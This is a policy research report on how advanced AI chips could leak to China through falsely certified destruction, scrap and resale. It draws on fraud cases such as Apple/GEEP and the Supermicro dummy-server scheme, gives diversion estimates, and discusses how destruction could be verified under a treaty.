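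The most important difference is probably the numbering. An ordinary chip's date and lot codes are printed on the package, where a workshop can remove them, and many chips share the same codes. Relabeling an AI chip doesn't change its ECID. If a supplier kept a list of the ECIDs of destroyed chips, finding one of them in a working server would prove the write-off false. The GAO's laboratory did something similar with date codes. But this works only if somebody reads the chip's ECID and checks it against the list, and the operator of a hidden data center is unlikely to allow that.

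Akhoundov suggests that high-end AI components are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and closely regulated, which might explain why reports didn't rise with chip sales in 2025. He doesn't test this explanation, and it would apply only to fakes and relabeled parts. Diverted AI chips are real, and they are worth more when they are harder to imitate.

### What carries over

Shortage drives both trades. About 60% of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025 were obsolete, so buyers could no longer get them from an authorized source. The military often needs such parts because it keeps equipment running for decades after chip makers stop producing the parts for it. Export controls put Chinese buyers of AI chips in the same position, even when the chip they want is still in production.

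Whether a chip works is also a poor guide to its history. In ERAI's 2025 data, 24% of the suspected counterfeits had passed an electrical test, 12% had failed one, and the rest had no reported electrical result. A tester may find little wrong with a used or discarded chip that still works. To trace where an AI chip has been, an inspector will need its identity and the records of its previous holders, and those records were the weakest part of the old supply chain. Nearly half of the 526 reports that the GAO studied did not name the supplier, and those that did often named only the last seller. A count of AI chips would have the same gap if its last record for a chip was "sold to a recycler".

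Vasquez's two test reports also show why certificates of destruction can be unreliable. A certificate is weak evidence if the person paying for it decides what it says, and a recycler that certifies its own work can falsify one without a laboratory's help.

Defense contractors kept quiet about most of the cases they found, even though they were the victims of the fraud and had a duty to deliver sound equipment. A company that discovers its written-off AI chips in use abroad has more reason to stay quiet, since it may have broken export law itself. Public cases of AI chips returning from scrap would therefore be rare even if the practice were fairly common, so their absence is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

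## How has equipment reported as destroyed ended up on sale?

Owners who want equipment destroyed usually hire a contractor and accept a certificate of destruction, the contractor's written statement that it has destroyed the listed items. Few owners watch the work. In the best-documented failures, some contractors falsified their records, one customer never read the papers it received, and some companies sold most of an object after legally destroying one part of it. These cases, none of which involves AI chips, show how destruction paperwork can fail and how the owners found out.

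### Apple and GEEP Canada

In November 2014 Apple hired GEEP Canada, a recycler in Barrie, Ontario, to destroy used devices. GEEP had 45 days to destroy each delivery and had to send Apple certificates of destruction, according to *The details on Apple’s lawsuit against recycling processor* (Paben, 2020), which draws on court filings. Apple kept its own list of serial numbers. From January 2015 to December 2017 it sent the plant 531,966 iPhones, 25,673 iPads and enough watches to bring the total to 576,916 devices, according to *Apple sues Ontario electronics recycling firm, claiming it stole nearly 100,000 products* (Schwartz, 2020).

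Apple audited the plant in August 2017 and says its auditors found two bins of unprocessed watches out of view of the security cameras, where the contract did not allow GEEP to keep them. Apple also checked serial numbers against mobile networks and found that about 18% of the devices it had sent to GEEP were active. In a lawsuit filed in January 2020, it alleged that GEEP's staff had moved devices out of camera view, altered the books to account for the missing weight, and shipped the devices out labeled as copper bearings. According to Apple, GEEP then issued certificates of destruction for devices it had sold.

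Both companies accept that the resale happened. GEEP stated in its filings that employees created or altered documents recording destruction that never took place. The companies disputed who was responsible. GEEP blamed three "rogue employees" and sued them, along with a scrap dealer that had allegedly bought the devices. Apple alleged that the scheme included senior managers and that GEEP's directors knew or should have known about it.

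The case never went to trial, and no court decided who was right. Apple applied to have it dismissed in January 2025, one day before it would have lapsed after five years of inactivity. Apple's reasons are unclear, according to AppleInsider's *Apple mysteriously drops $23 million lawsuit against recycler accused of stealing iPhones*.

The number of devices is also less certain than the headlines suggest. Apple alleged at least 99,975. Hellard's *Apple recycling partner accused of reselling over 100,000 devices* gives 103,845, which is exactly 18% of everything Apple sent and so appears to have been calculated from that percentage. Apple's figure is about 18% of the iPhones and iPads alone, so the difference may come from whether the watches are included.

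The confirmed weight doesn't match Apple's count either. Apple says GEEP confirmed that at least 11,766 pounds of devices left the plant intact. At 130 grams each, roughly the weight of an iPhone 6, that is about 41,000 phones, well under half the number Apple alleged. If Apple's count is right, an investigator who relied on the confirmed weight would have missed most of the loss.

Apple described the devices as non-functioning and told reporters that rebuilt ones could be unsafe. 9to5Mac's *100,000 iPhones stolen instead of scrapped* (2024), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that many of the devices Apple took back in fact worked fully. It also reports that Apple paid GEEP to shred more than 250,000 devices a year, and suggests that Apple let the lawsuit lapse to avoid admitting this publicly. Apple conceded in its claim that even damaged devices can be worth a lot on the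 gray market.

In a similar case brought in 2015, Microsoft alleged that a recycler in Phoenix had allowed the resale of more than 70,000 Office key cards it was supposed to destroy. Buyers presumably wanted the software license that came with each card, since the card itself was nearly worthless. The recycler said it had suspected an employee and alerted the police. According to Paben, the two companies settled in early 2017 on undisclosed terms.

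### Morgan Stanley's data centers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, set out its findings on the Morgan Stanley case in *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022). The firm, Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business, accepted a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, which were never tested at trial.

In 2016 Morgan Stanley closed two data centers and hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to take away about 4,900 devices, including about 1,000 hard drives in storage arrays. The contract called for a specialist recycler to wipe the devices and resell them, with 60% to 70% of the proceeds going to Morgan Stanley, and for certificates to cover any devices it destroyed instead. So the main promise the movers broke was that nobody would sell a drive with customers' data still on it.

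At first the recycler logged each device in a database that Morgan Stanley could open at any time but never did. Early in the project the movers dropped the recycler and began selling the drives to a second company, which understood that they had already been wiped. This company issued "certificates of indemnification", in which it stated only that it had taken possession of the devices and accepted the risk of loss. The movers emailed these to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. Morgan Stanley didn't read them and kept paying for wiping that wasn't being done.

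The drives passed through at least one more reseller, and some reached an online auction site. In October 2017 a consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley that he had bought some of them and could read the firm's data. Morgan Stanley bought those drives back, and in 2021 it recovered another 14, 13 of which held customers' personal information. The vast majority of the drives were still missing when the SEC published its order in September 2022.

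The movers had also taken 8,000 backup tapes from one of the data centers. Morgan Stanley's only evidence that anyone destroyed them is an email from about 18 months later, in which the second company said the tapes had gone to an incinerator. The company added that its lot number for the tapes differed from Morgan Stanley's.

Morgan Stanley's written rules for tapes were strict. A contractor had to destroy them within 24 hours and name the method on the certificate, and Morgan Stanley had to check a random sample. The SEC found that none of the 40,000 tapes the movers handled in 2015 and 2016 met these rules. In May 2017, Morgan Stanley nevertheless lowered its risk rating for the movers from "moderate" to "low".

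Even an honest certificate can be hard to check. In 2017 the movers supplied one for 61 servers, but Morgan Stanley's rules required it to identify each of the 244 hard drives inside. The serial numbers on the corrected certificate did not match the firm's records, because each drive carried several numbers and the two sides had recorded different ones. The drives had already been destroyed, so Morgan Stanley had to ask the manufacturers to confirm that the drives had belonged to it. AI modules could easily cause the same confusion, because a board and the package on it have separate numbers.

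E-Scrap News, a trade publication, puts the total cost to Morgan Stanley at over $163 million, including an earlier $60 million fine and a $68.2 million settlement with customers. The customers alleged that the firm canceled a contract with IBM for this work to save about $100,000. Nearly all of the cost came from the exposure of personal data. HBM keeps no data once the power is off, so an owner whose retired AI chips were diverted would have no customers to compensate and less reason to supervise its contractor.

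### Trackers in old monitors

The Basel Action Network (BAN), a Seattle group that campaigns against the trade in hazardous waste, secretly put GPS trackers in 205 old monitors and printers, then delivered 152 to recyclers and the rest to charities and shops. Hopson and Puckett (2016) report in *Scam Recycling* that 40% of the devices given to recyclers left the United States, compared with 15% of the others. Of the 72 companies with websites that BAN found along the export routes, at least 18 claimed to handle such waste only within the country. A follow-up a year later recorded 16 more exports involving seven companies, according to YubaNet (2017).

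With 152 devices, the 40% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A bigger problem with applying it to AI chips is that BAN deliberately chose hazardous equipment, which costs money to recycle properly, so recyclers gained by getting rid of it cheaply. More than half of the exported devices went to junkyards in Hong Kong, where workers smashed them for materials. The study is good evidence that recyclers break promises about disposal, but it provides little information about how often they resell working machines.

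Certification did not reliably show which recyclers exported. Companies certified under the R2 standard had a higher export rate than uncertified companies, while those certified under the rival e-Stewards standard had the lowest. BAN created e-Stewards, so it has an interest in that comparison. But the American Ceramic Society notes that BAN also exposed one of its own long-time e-Stewards partners, Total Reclaim.

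Total Reclaim, the largest electronics recycler in the American Northwest, had promised its customers, including the City of Seattle, that it would not export hazardous waste to developing countries. But from 2008 to 2015 it secretly shipped at least 8.3 million pounds of flat-screen monitors to Hong Kong. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Owners of Northwest’s Largest Electronics Recycling Firm Sentenced to Prison*), the owners falsified documents, lied to customers and kept the monitors at an undisclosed site until they could ship them.

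BAN used trackers to expose the fraud in 2014. When BAN told the owners what it had found, they altered hundreds of shipping records to cover it up. In April 2019 a federal judge sentenced each owner to 28 months in prison for conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and they agreed to pay $945,663 in restitution. The judge said the conduct had lasted seven years and had stopped only because they were caught.

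In an earlier experiment, in 2011, BAN fixed trackers to the plastic housings of ten old monitors in California, and five went abroad. BAN's staff followed two of them to plastics recyclers in southern China. The glass and circuit boards had gone elsewhere, and nobody there would say where. Similarly, a tracker in the case of an AI server would not show where the modules went if a recycler took them out and sold the case for metal.

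### Military surplus

The US Department of Defense gives sensitive equipment a code that specifies how it must be disposed of. Code D means total destruction. In June 2005, officials assured Congress that their controls kept such items away from the public. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) then tried to buy some.

GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2006) describes how an investigator used an invented identity to open an account with the contractor that sold the Defense Department's surplus. An official noticed that the investigator's details matched no records and that he had no credit history, but he got approval by sending a fake utility bill. He then paid $914 for sensitive items that had cost the military $461,427. One was a timing unit, bought for $343,695 and sold for $65, that was listed as unserviceable but seemed to work. A mixed lot of 591 items contained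 12 microcircuits for the F-14 fighter, all coded for destruction.

In this case, the paperwork went wrong before anyone could certify anything. Some military units entered the wrong code or put restricted items into lots of harmless goods. Staff at the disposal offices didn't check the codes on arrival, and neither did the sales contractor. The department or its contractor apparently did withdraw 113 sensitive parts from five other sales, but the GAO counted 2,669 sensitive items sold to at least 79 buyers in about eight months.

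Other GAO investigators posed as employees of a defense contractor, entered two disposal warehouses and left with about $1.1 million of equipment, which the staff helped them load into a van. The equipment included two handheld organizers with tags certifying that their hard drives had been removed, although such organizers don't have hard drives. The only effective check came from the real contractor, which had been monitoring requests made in its name. It noticed some that it didn't recognize and telephoned the investigators shortly after they left the second site.

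### Guns destroyed in one part

Many American police forces promise to destroy guns that people hand in at buybacks. In December 2023 the New York Times reported that disposal companies were selling parts from some of these guns. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1019 analysis* (2024) explains how the companies could do this without lying or breaking any law.

Under federal law, the "firearm" is the frame or receiver, the part that holds the others together and carries the serial number. A company that crushes this part has legally destroyed the gun and can sell the barrel, trigger, grip and springs as a kit. A buyer who adds a new frame has a working gun, and if the new frame has no serial number, the police can't trace the gun.

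Supporters of the California bill noted that some companies destroy guns for free. An owner has reason to be suspicious of a free service, because the company has to make money somehow, most likely by selling the parts. The bill, which became law in September 2024, requires police forces to destroy every part of a gun, including attachments such as sights.

Other states have passed similar laws. Michigan's state police acknowledged in 2024 that their disposal method had destroyed only the frame or receiver, and that a private company had sold the other parts. They changed the practice, and the governor signed the new rule into law in January 2025, according to The Independent's *New Michigan law requires destruction of guns turned in during community buybacks* (2025). Maryland passed a law in May 2026 that covers each gun and "all its component parts", according to LegiScan's summary, *MD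 SB775* (2026).

A rule for AI chips could leave the same gap. If it treats the module as the chip and the serial number is on the board, a contractor could shred the board and keep a working package. If it covers only the processor, the HBM stacks may survive, and a company short of memory might want them. The certificate would be accurate in both cases. The definition has to name at least the processor dies and the HBM.

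### Motives, certificates and witnesses

The table compares the cases on the points that matter most for a count.

| Case | Resale value against scrap value | Who certified destruction | Independent witness | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and GEEP | Much higher, even for damaged devices | The recycler | None known; the plant's cameras had blind spots | Apple's audit and mobile-network data |
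| Morgan Stanley | High enough that the contract shared the proceeds | Nobody, after the movers dropped the recycler | None | A buyer who found data on the drives |
| Total Reclaim | Low; the company gained by avoiding the cost of recycling | The recycler kept false records | Auditors, whom the owners deceived | Hidden trackers |
| Military surplus | Tiny compared with the purchase price | Nobody; the items never reached destruction | None | Undercover purchases |
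| Guns | A kit of parts is worth more than the metal | Varied or unreported; crushing one part met the federal definition | None reported | A newspaper investigation |

A high resale price explains GEEP but not Total Reclaim, whose monitors were a burden. What a dishonest contractor gains is better described as

gain = resale value − scrap value + cost of the disposal it skips

Total Reclaim's decisive incentive was avoiding the cost of proper disposal, which prosecutors put at about $2.6 million, or 31 cents a pound. For AI chips, the main incentive is resale value. At $3,650 for a used A100, diverting one would earn as much as Total Reclaim saved on nearly 12,000 pounds of monitors. People went to prison over the smaller sum per item, so contractors will be tempted by the larger one.

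In the cases where someone certified destruction, whoever certified it stood to gain from not carrying it out. Even a quick look at Morgan Stanley's paperwork could have revealed the problem, because the letterhead belonged to a company the firm had never approved. The false certificates from GEEP were probably harder to spot by reading them, and Apple needed evidence from outside the plant to learn how many there were.

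Audits were of limited help. Total Reclaim deceived its auditors for years by keeping the monitors somewhere they didn't know about. Apple's auditors found the two bins of watches, but by then most of the devices had presumably left. An auditor who visits occasionally sees what is in the building that day, but not the equipment that has already been diverted.

These cases can't show how often certificates are false. Each became public because somebody outside the disposal company had a way of finding out. Where nobody did, the records would still list all the equipment as destroyed.

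### Would anyone notice a returned AI chip?

Apple could count the missing phones because a phone connects to a mobile network when someone uses it. Apple noted that this method would miss iPads with only Wi-Fi, and might miss devices taken before 2015 if they had gone out of use before it checked. Without the network data, Apple's evidence would have been two bins of watches and some discrepancies in the weights.

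Like the Wi-Fi iPad, an AI chip in a closed data center doesn't need a mobile network. In principle, its operator can install the software, load a model and disconnect the site from the internet. Published evidence is lacking on whether current AI chips would reveal their presence in such a site, but nothing about the GEEP case suggests that they would. A warranty claim or a request for help from the supplier might expose a chip, but someone hiding chips would avoid both. If a chip stopped working unless its supplier regularly renewed permission, the supplier could refuse to renew a unit listed as destroyed.

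Resold AI chips are also unlikely to be reported the way Morgan Stanley's drives were. The consultant in Oklahoma knew whom to email because the drives still held Morgan Stanley's data. An AI chip has an ECID, but a buyer can't tell from that number who used to own the chip or whether a contractor has certified its destruction. Only someone with access to the supplier's records could find out, and a black-market buyer has no reason to ask.

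BAN and the GAO used methods that don't depend on self-reporting equipment or an honest buyer. An owner could include a few marked modules in what it sends to its recycler and see whether any turn up for sale. Investigators could also buy used AI chips and compare their ECIDs with a list of write-offs. Both methods would work best against a thief or a dishonest contractor who needs to find customers. A state that writes off its own chips and keeps them running doesn't need to send them to a recycler or sell them.

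## Have AI chips been diverted through these routes, and how many could be?

Smugglers have moved large numbers of AI chips to China, but none of the well-documented cases began with a false write-off. In most of them, an intermediary bought new servers and lied about who would use them. A rough estimate, based on mid-range assumptions, is that scrap, returns and retirement could add about 22,000 H100-equivalents a year, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. That is about a twentieth of the 480,000 that smugglers moved to China in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most recent detailed estimate.

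### The known cases, sorted by route

Most public cases follow one of these routes:

- Front companies abroad order servers, supposedly for their own use, and ship them on to China. The largest example is the Supermicro case, described below. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The nine reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).
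- Straw buyers in the United States pose as ordinary customers and export the chips under false papers. The group that shipped 400 A100s used a company called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never completed a real-estate deal. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes another case, in which the owner of a technology company allegedly sent servers to China through third countries.
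- Cloud companies import chips for data centers that later hold fewer than expected. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites.
- Chinese institutions buy restricted chips as part of larger contracts. C4ADS (2026) found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, through companies without the usual credentials.

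C4ADS also traced 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of eight new H100s. Used equipment would be easiest to overlook in shipments of this size, because customs records probably contain little information about a machine's condition. The larger cases clearly involved new goods. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of allegations, and in both the buyers ordered from manufacturers or imported new hardware.

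### The dummy servers

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan general manager Steven Chang and a broker named Willy Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme.

Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Between 2024 and 2025 Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in about three weeks in the spring of 2025.

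The size of the orders worried Supermicro's compliance staff, who stopped some shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang worked to get the stops lifted, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it had bought.

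The auditors still expected to see servers, so the group filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers there in August 2025, according to EconoTimes. If each one stood in for a server with eight chips, the audit recorded as present nearly 17,000 chips that had already gone to China.

The Commerce Department did its own inspection that December. The night before, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

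Sun pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask him to. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large. Supermicro, which prosecutors have not charged, says the three men deceived it.

A matching serial-number sticker doesn't prove that the original hardware is present. An inspector who only compares stickers with a list will pass a warehouse full of dummies with matching stickers, however many are checked. Opening a few of the cases or switching on a few machines would probably have ended the scheme in August.

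Inspections of destroyed equipment have the same weakness. If someone moves a server's label to a dummy and sends the dummy to a recycler, a witness can honestly report that the recycler crushed the listed server. Dummies may be harder to detect at a recycler than in a warehouse, because nobody expects scrap to work and nothing is left to examine after it is crushed. No known case of AI chip smuggling used this method, but the people in the Supermicro case allegedly had both the dummies and the labels.

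### Spare parts as a cover story

Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation centered on Houston, is the case closest to the warranty and repair trade. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the businessman Alan Hsu pleaded guilty to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. In a related scheme, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers listed the goods as adapters.

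In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement by a Commerce Department agent, Fox (2025), describes the seizure of about $30 million of chips and servers from a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025. The smugglers thought an undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered him $1 million to return them. Before paying, they sent six inspectors, who opened every box and checked the contents against an inventory, a more careful inspection than Supermicro's auditors allegedly made.

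After the government permanently detained the goods, members of the network discussed what to write on the compliance papers. For loose modules and H200 cards, one of them suggested a domestic end use, "stock for maintenance services". Nothing in the complaint suggests that any of the chips came from scrap, returns or repairs. But someone in the network evidently thought a stock of spare modules would seem normal to an export official, and it probably would, since operators do keep spares.

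The complaint also covers a separate shipment of 85 loose A100 modules worth about $663,000, which a Massachusetts retailer had sold to a company in Singapore. Fox does not mention whether the modules were new. It isn't clear from the price, because at about $7,800 each they cost less than a new A100 in 2023 but much more than a used one in 2026. A count that recorded only the model and the seller would not show whether they were new either.

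### Nvidia's position

Nvidia long denied that buyers were diverting its most advanced chips to China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that this was his first public admission. Huang said that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and blamed the long supply chain. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the chips leak "from our customers' customers' customer".

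His account of Megaspeed shows how hard it is to check even new machines. Chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to look inside. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. So the 50,000 missing chips may be in China, in unopened boxes or somewhere else.

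Nvidia also argues that smuggled machines are a bad purchase because it provides no service or support for them, according to a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026).

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimated the total in April 2026 by two methods. The first starts with the 282,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations from 2024 and 2025, and in simplified form works like this:

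chips smuggled = chips alleged × share of allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling detected

Nobody knows what share of diverted chips is detected. Epoch AI uses a middle value of 25%, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion, and allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting median is about 530,000, which implies that the model counts roughly half of the alleged chips as having reached China.

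The second method starts with sales in the Chinese market. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a vendor. For 2024, the model assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The median result is about 700,000 chips.

Combining the two methods gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

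Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from that work, and the newsletter ChinaTalk also used it for its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

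The first method would miss a chip from a recycler unless someone had made a public allegation, but the second would count it, because a vendor in Shenzhen may sell an H100 whatever its history. The second method's median is higher by about 170,000. Written-off chips could explain some of that gap, but the ranges overlap so much that the gap may not be real.

### How many chips false write-offs could add

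An estimate of losses through failed chips needs five inputs:

chips lost per year = chips installed × failure rate × share scrapped × share falsely scrapped × share repairable

Only the first input has a reasonably reliable source. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's total, about 22 million were installed at the end of 2025. Since the 3% is rounded, the total could be between 19 and 26 million.

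| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed, in H100-equivalents | 22 million | 22 million | 22 million | Derived from Epoch AI |
| Fail in a year | 2% | 5% | 9% | High figure from *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*; others assumed |
| Scrapped after failing | 20% | 40% | 60% | Middle figure from one interviewee in the same work; others assumed |
| Falsely scrapped | 1% | 5% | 18% | High figure from Apple's recycler in Canada; others assumed |
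| Working or repairable | 10% | 30% | 60% | Assumed |
| Lost per year | 90 | 6,600 | 128,000 | |

The high case is about 1,400 times the low one, and the share falsely scrapped accounts for more of that difference than any other input. No one has measured that share for AI chips. Apple's 18% comes from a case that became famous because so much went wrong, so it makes sense only as a high value. The last input is also hard to estimate, because most chips that Nvidia scraps have damaged silicon and are worth little, but a dishonest employee would choose the best ones or write off chips that had never failed.

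For retired servers the calculation is similar:

chips lost per year = chips installed × share retired × share passed to outside firms × share diverted × share working

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed, in H100-equivalents | 22 million | 22 million | 22 million | Derived from Epoch AI |
| Retired in a year | 1% | 2.5% | 8% | Assumed |
| Passed to outside firms | 50% | 70% | 90% | Assumed |
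| Diverted | 1% | 5% | 18% | As in the first table |
| Working or repairable | 70% | 80% | 90% | Assumed |
| Lost per year | 770 | 15,400 | 257,000 | |

The retirement rates are low because companies installed most of today's computing power recently and because older chips count for less. An A100 is only about a third of an H100-equivalent. In a fleet of constant size, about a fifth of the machines would retire each year, since they last about five years.

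Together, the two tables give about 860 H100-equivalents a year in the low case, 22,000 in the middle case and 385,000 in the high case. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000. The high case comes close, but it requires every input to be at its worst at the same time, which is unlikely.

Comparing the whole pool of chips with the number smuggled avoids having to guess what share is diverted. In the middle case, about 440,000 H100-equivalents a year leave through these two channels in usable or repairable condition. Even if all of them went to forbidden buyers, the total would be slightly below the 2025 smuggling figure. With the high values for the other inputs, the pool grows to about 2.1 million, and diverting 22% of it would match smuggling.

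The tables probably overstate the problem in one way, because the world total presumably includes chips that Google and others design for themselves, which outsiders can hardly use. But the tables leave out factory rejects and failed chips that customers may lawfully keep. They count losses worldwide, whereas Epoch AI counts only chips that reached China.

### Will these routes matter more later?

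Smugglers have little reason to buy old servers as long as they can buy new ones. The Supermicro group allegedly moved $510 million of servers in about three weeks. To match that value with used A100s at $3,650 each, a smuggler would have to collect about 140,000 of them, in mixed condition, from many owners.

Expected failure rates also limit how many false failures a company can plausibly report. At a failure rate of 8%, a company with Megaspeed's 136,000 chips could plausibly report about 11,000 failures in a year, but it could not explain 50,000 missing chips that way. A front company that refuses to open its boxes can hide far more, at least until the supplier stops selling to it.

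New servers may not stay this easy for smugglers to get, however. In November 2026, according to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licenses for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Two bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have bipartisan support. If these measures work, smugglers will look for chips that the measures don't cover. Shortages have already pushed some buyers toward older models.

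CNAS proposes that owners notify the government whenever they re-export a controlled chip or transfer it to someone else. The government could then count honest sales of used servers, but it would miss chips that a recycler certifies as destroyed and then sells, because the recycler would not report the transfer. Tracking sales more closely would also make these false certificates more valuable.

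The number of chips retired each year will grow regardless of the rules. If the 22 million H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2025 retire evenly over five years, 4.4 million will retire each year. With the other middle values from the table, about 123,000 a year would be diverted, eight times the present figure. By then these chips will be a smaller share of the world's computing power, so each diverted chip may matter less.

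Smuggled chips create demand for broken ones. If 660,000 H100-equivalents fail at about 8% a year, their owners need to repair or replace about 53,000 annually, and Nvidia won't help them. A failed module that an American company regards as waste could supply a board, a cooler or a working package. Salvage could therefore help keep smuggled chips running, even if it never became a major source of additional chips.

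For export controls, the first argument looks stronger for the next few years. But under a treaty that tracked every new chip from the factory, front companies would find it much harder to buy unrecorded servers, so the remaining leaks would matter more. Even the low case produces about 860 H100-equivalents a year, enough for a data center that Scher and colleagues think authorities might miss, though one buyer would have to gather the chips from many different owners.

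The lack of known cases does little to settle whether chips are diverted through these routes, because investigators find front companies by following orders, payments and shipments of new goods, and a chip that someone has written off generates none of these. Prosecutors could provide better evidence with little extra effort by recording in charging documents whether seized chips were new, used or repaired. In the New Jersey seizure, agents could examine 43 loose A100 modules and 29 motherboards, but the complaint does not record where the parts had been before.

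## What would it take to verify that an AI chip has been destroyed?

The most detailed published proposal for verifying the destruction of AI chips is a few lines in an appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker imagines a treaty that lets states keep advanced AI chips only in declared factories, data centers, storage sites and "elimination facilities", or briefly in transit between them. Staff at an elimination facility, which destroys chips that nobody will use again, could falsely report that they had melted a batch, so Baker suggests that inspectors attend the destruction and that unattended cameras record it. Alternatively, the treaty could require owners to store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete.

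Baker wanted to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, but did not go as far as recommending this system. The outline does not specify how thoroughly a facility must break up a chip, how an inspector would identify it, or what to do with a chip that no longer responds. Armies, drug regulators and arms inspectors have faced similar problems. Their written procedures can supply most of the missing steps, although there is no public record of anyone using them on AI chips.

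### Waiting until the chips are obsolete

Storage looks simplest because it needs no shredder and no agreement on what counts as destroyed. Baker includes the waiting period among measures that together seem at least 90% likely to reveal an attempt to hide large numbers of chips.

That judgment depends on how fast chips lose their value, and prices in 2026 suggest that they lose it slowly. In June 2026, servers with A100s, a chip released in 2020, cost about three times as much in China as they had in late 2025. An A100 would have to stay in storage until well over six years after its release to become worthless, and nobody could have set the right storage period in advance.

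A treaty could keep old chips useful for even longer. Chips become obsolete because better ones replace them, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let its council cap the production of new ones. Under a strict cap, a chip might be nearly as useful after five years in storage as it was at the start.

The stores would also be large. The middle case of the estimate for false write-offs implies that owners scrap or hand to outside firms about 825,000 H100-equivalents a year. If all of these went into storage for five years, the stores would hold about 4.1 million H100-equivalents. Even at $3,650 each, the price of a used A100, they would be worth $15 billion. That would attract thieves, and a government that decided to leave the treaty could quickly put the chips back into use.

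Storing chips for a few months is easier to defend, though someone still has to destroy them eventually. Storage lets an owner collect enough chips to justify an inspector's visit, and the chips stay on the count in the meantime.

### Deciding what "destroyed" means

*Defense Demilitarization* (2022), a US Department of Defense manual on disposing of military property, defines demilitarization as eliminating an item's functional capabilities and its military design features. The rule covers broken items as well as working ones. AI chips need the same rule because a broken A100 can be worth thousands of dollars to a repair shop in Shenzhen.

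The manual also defines scrap strictly, as an item that is beyond repair and has lost its original identity, form and function. An intact or recognizable part on the US export-control list is not scrap, even if it no longer works. Advanced AI chips are on that list, so a dead H100 in one piece would not count as scrap.

Some equipment is sensitive only in certain places, which the manual calls key points. The military must destroy those and can recycle the rest. In an AI module, the key points are the processor dies and the HBM stacks. Workshops can't easily separate the dies from the stacks, so the simplest rule would require destroying the whole package, with no die or stack left in one piece. The rule has to name both, or a contractor could sell whatever the rule leaves out, as gun-disposal companies did. The circuit board is a harder choice, because recycling it saves money but an empty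 board is also a spare part for someone repairing smuggled chips.

Rejects from chip factories need the same treatment. The Department of Defense requires its staff to assess partly finished items, including those left over from repairs. A similar rule for AI chips would cover loose dies, failed stacks and packages that were never mounted on a board.

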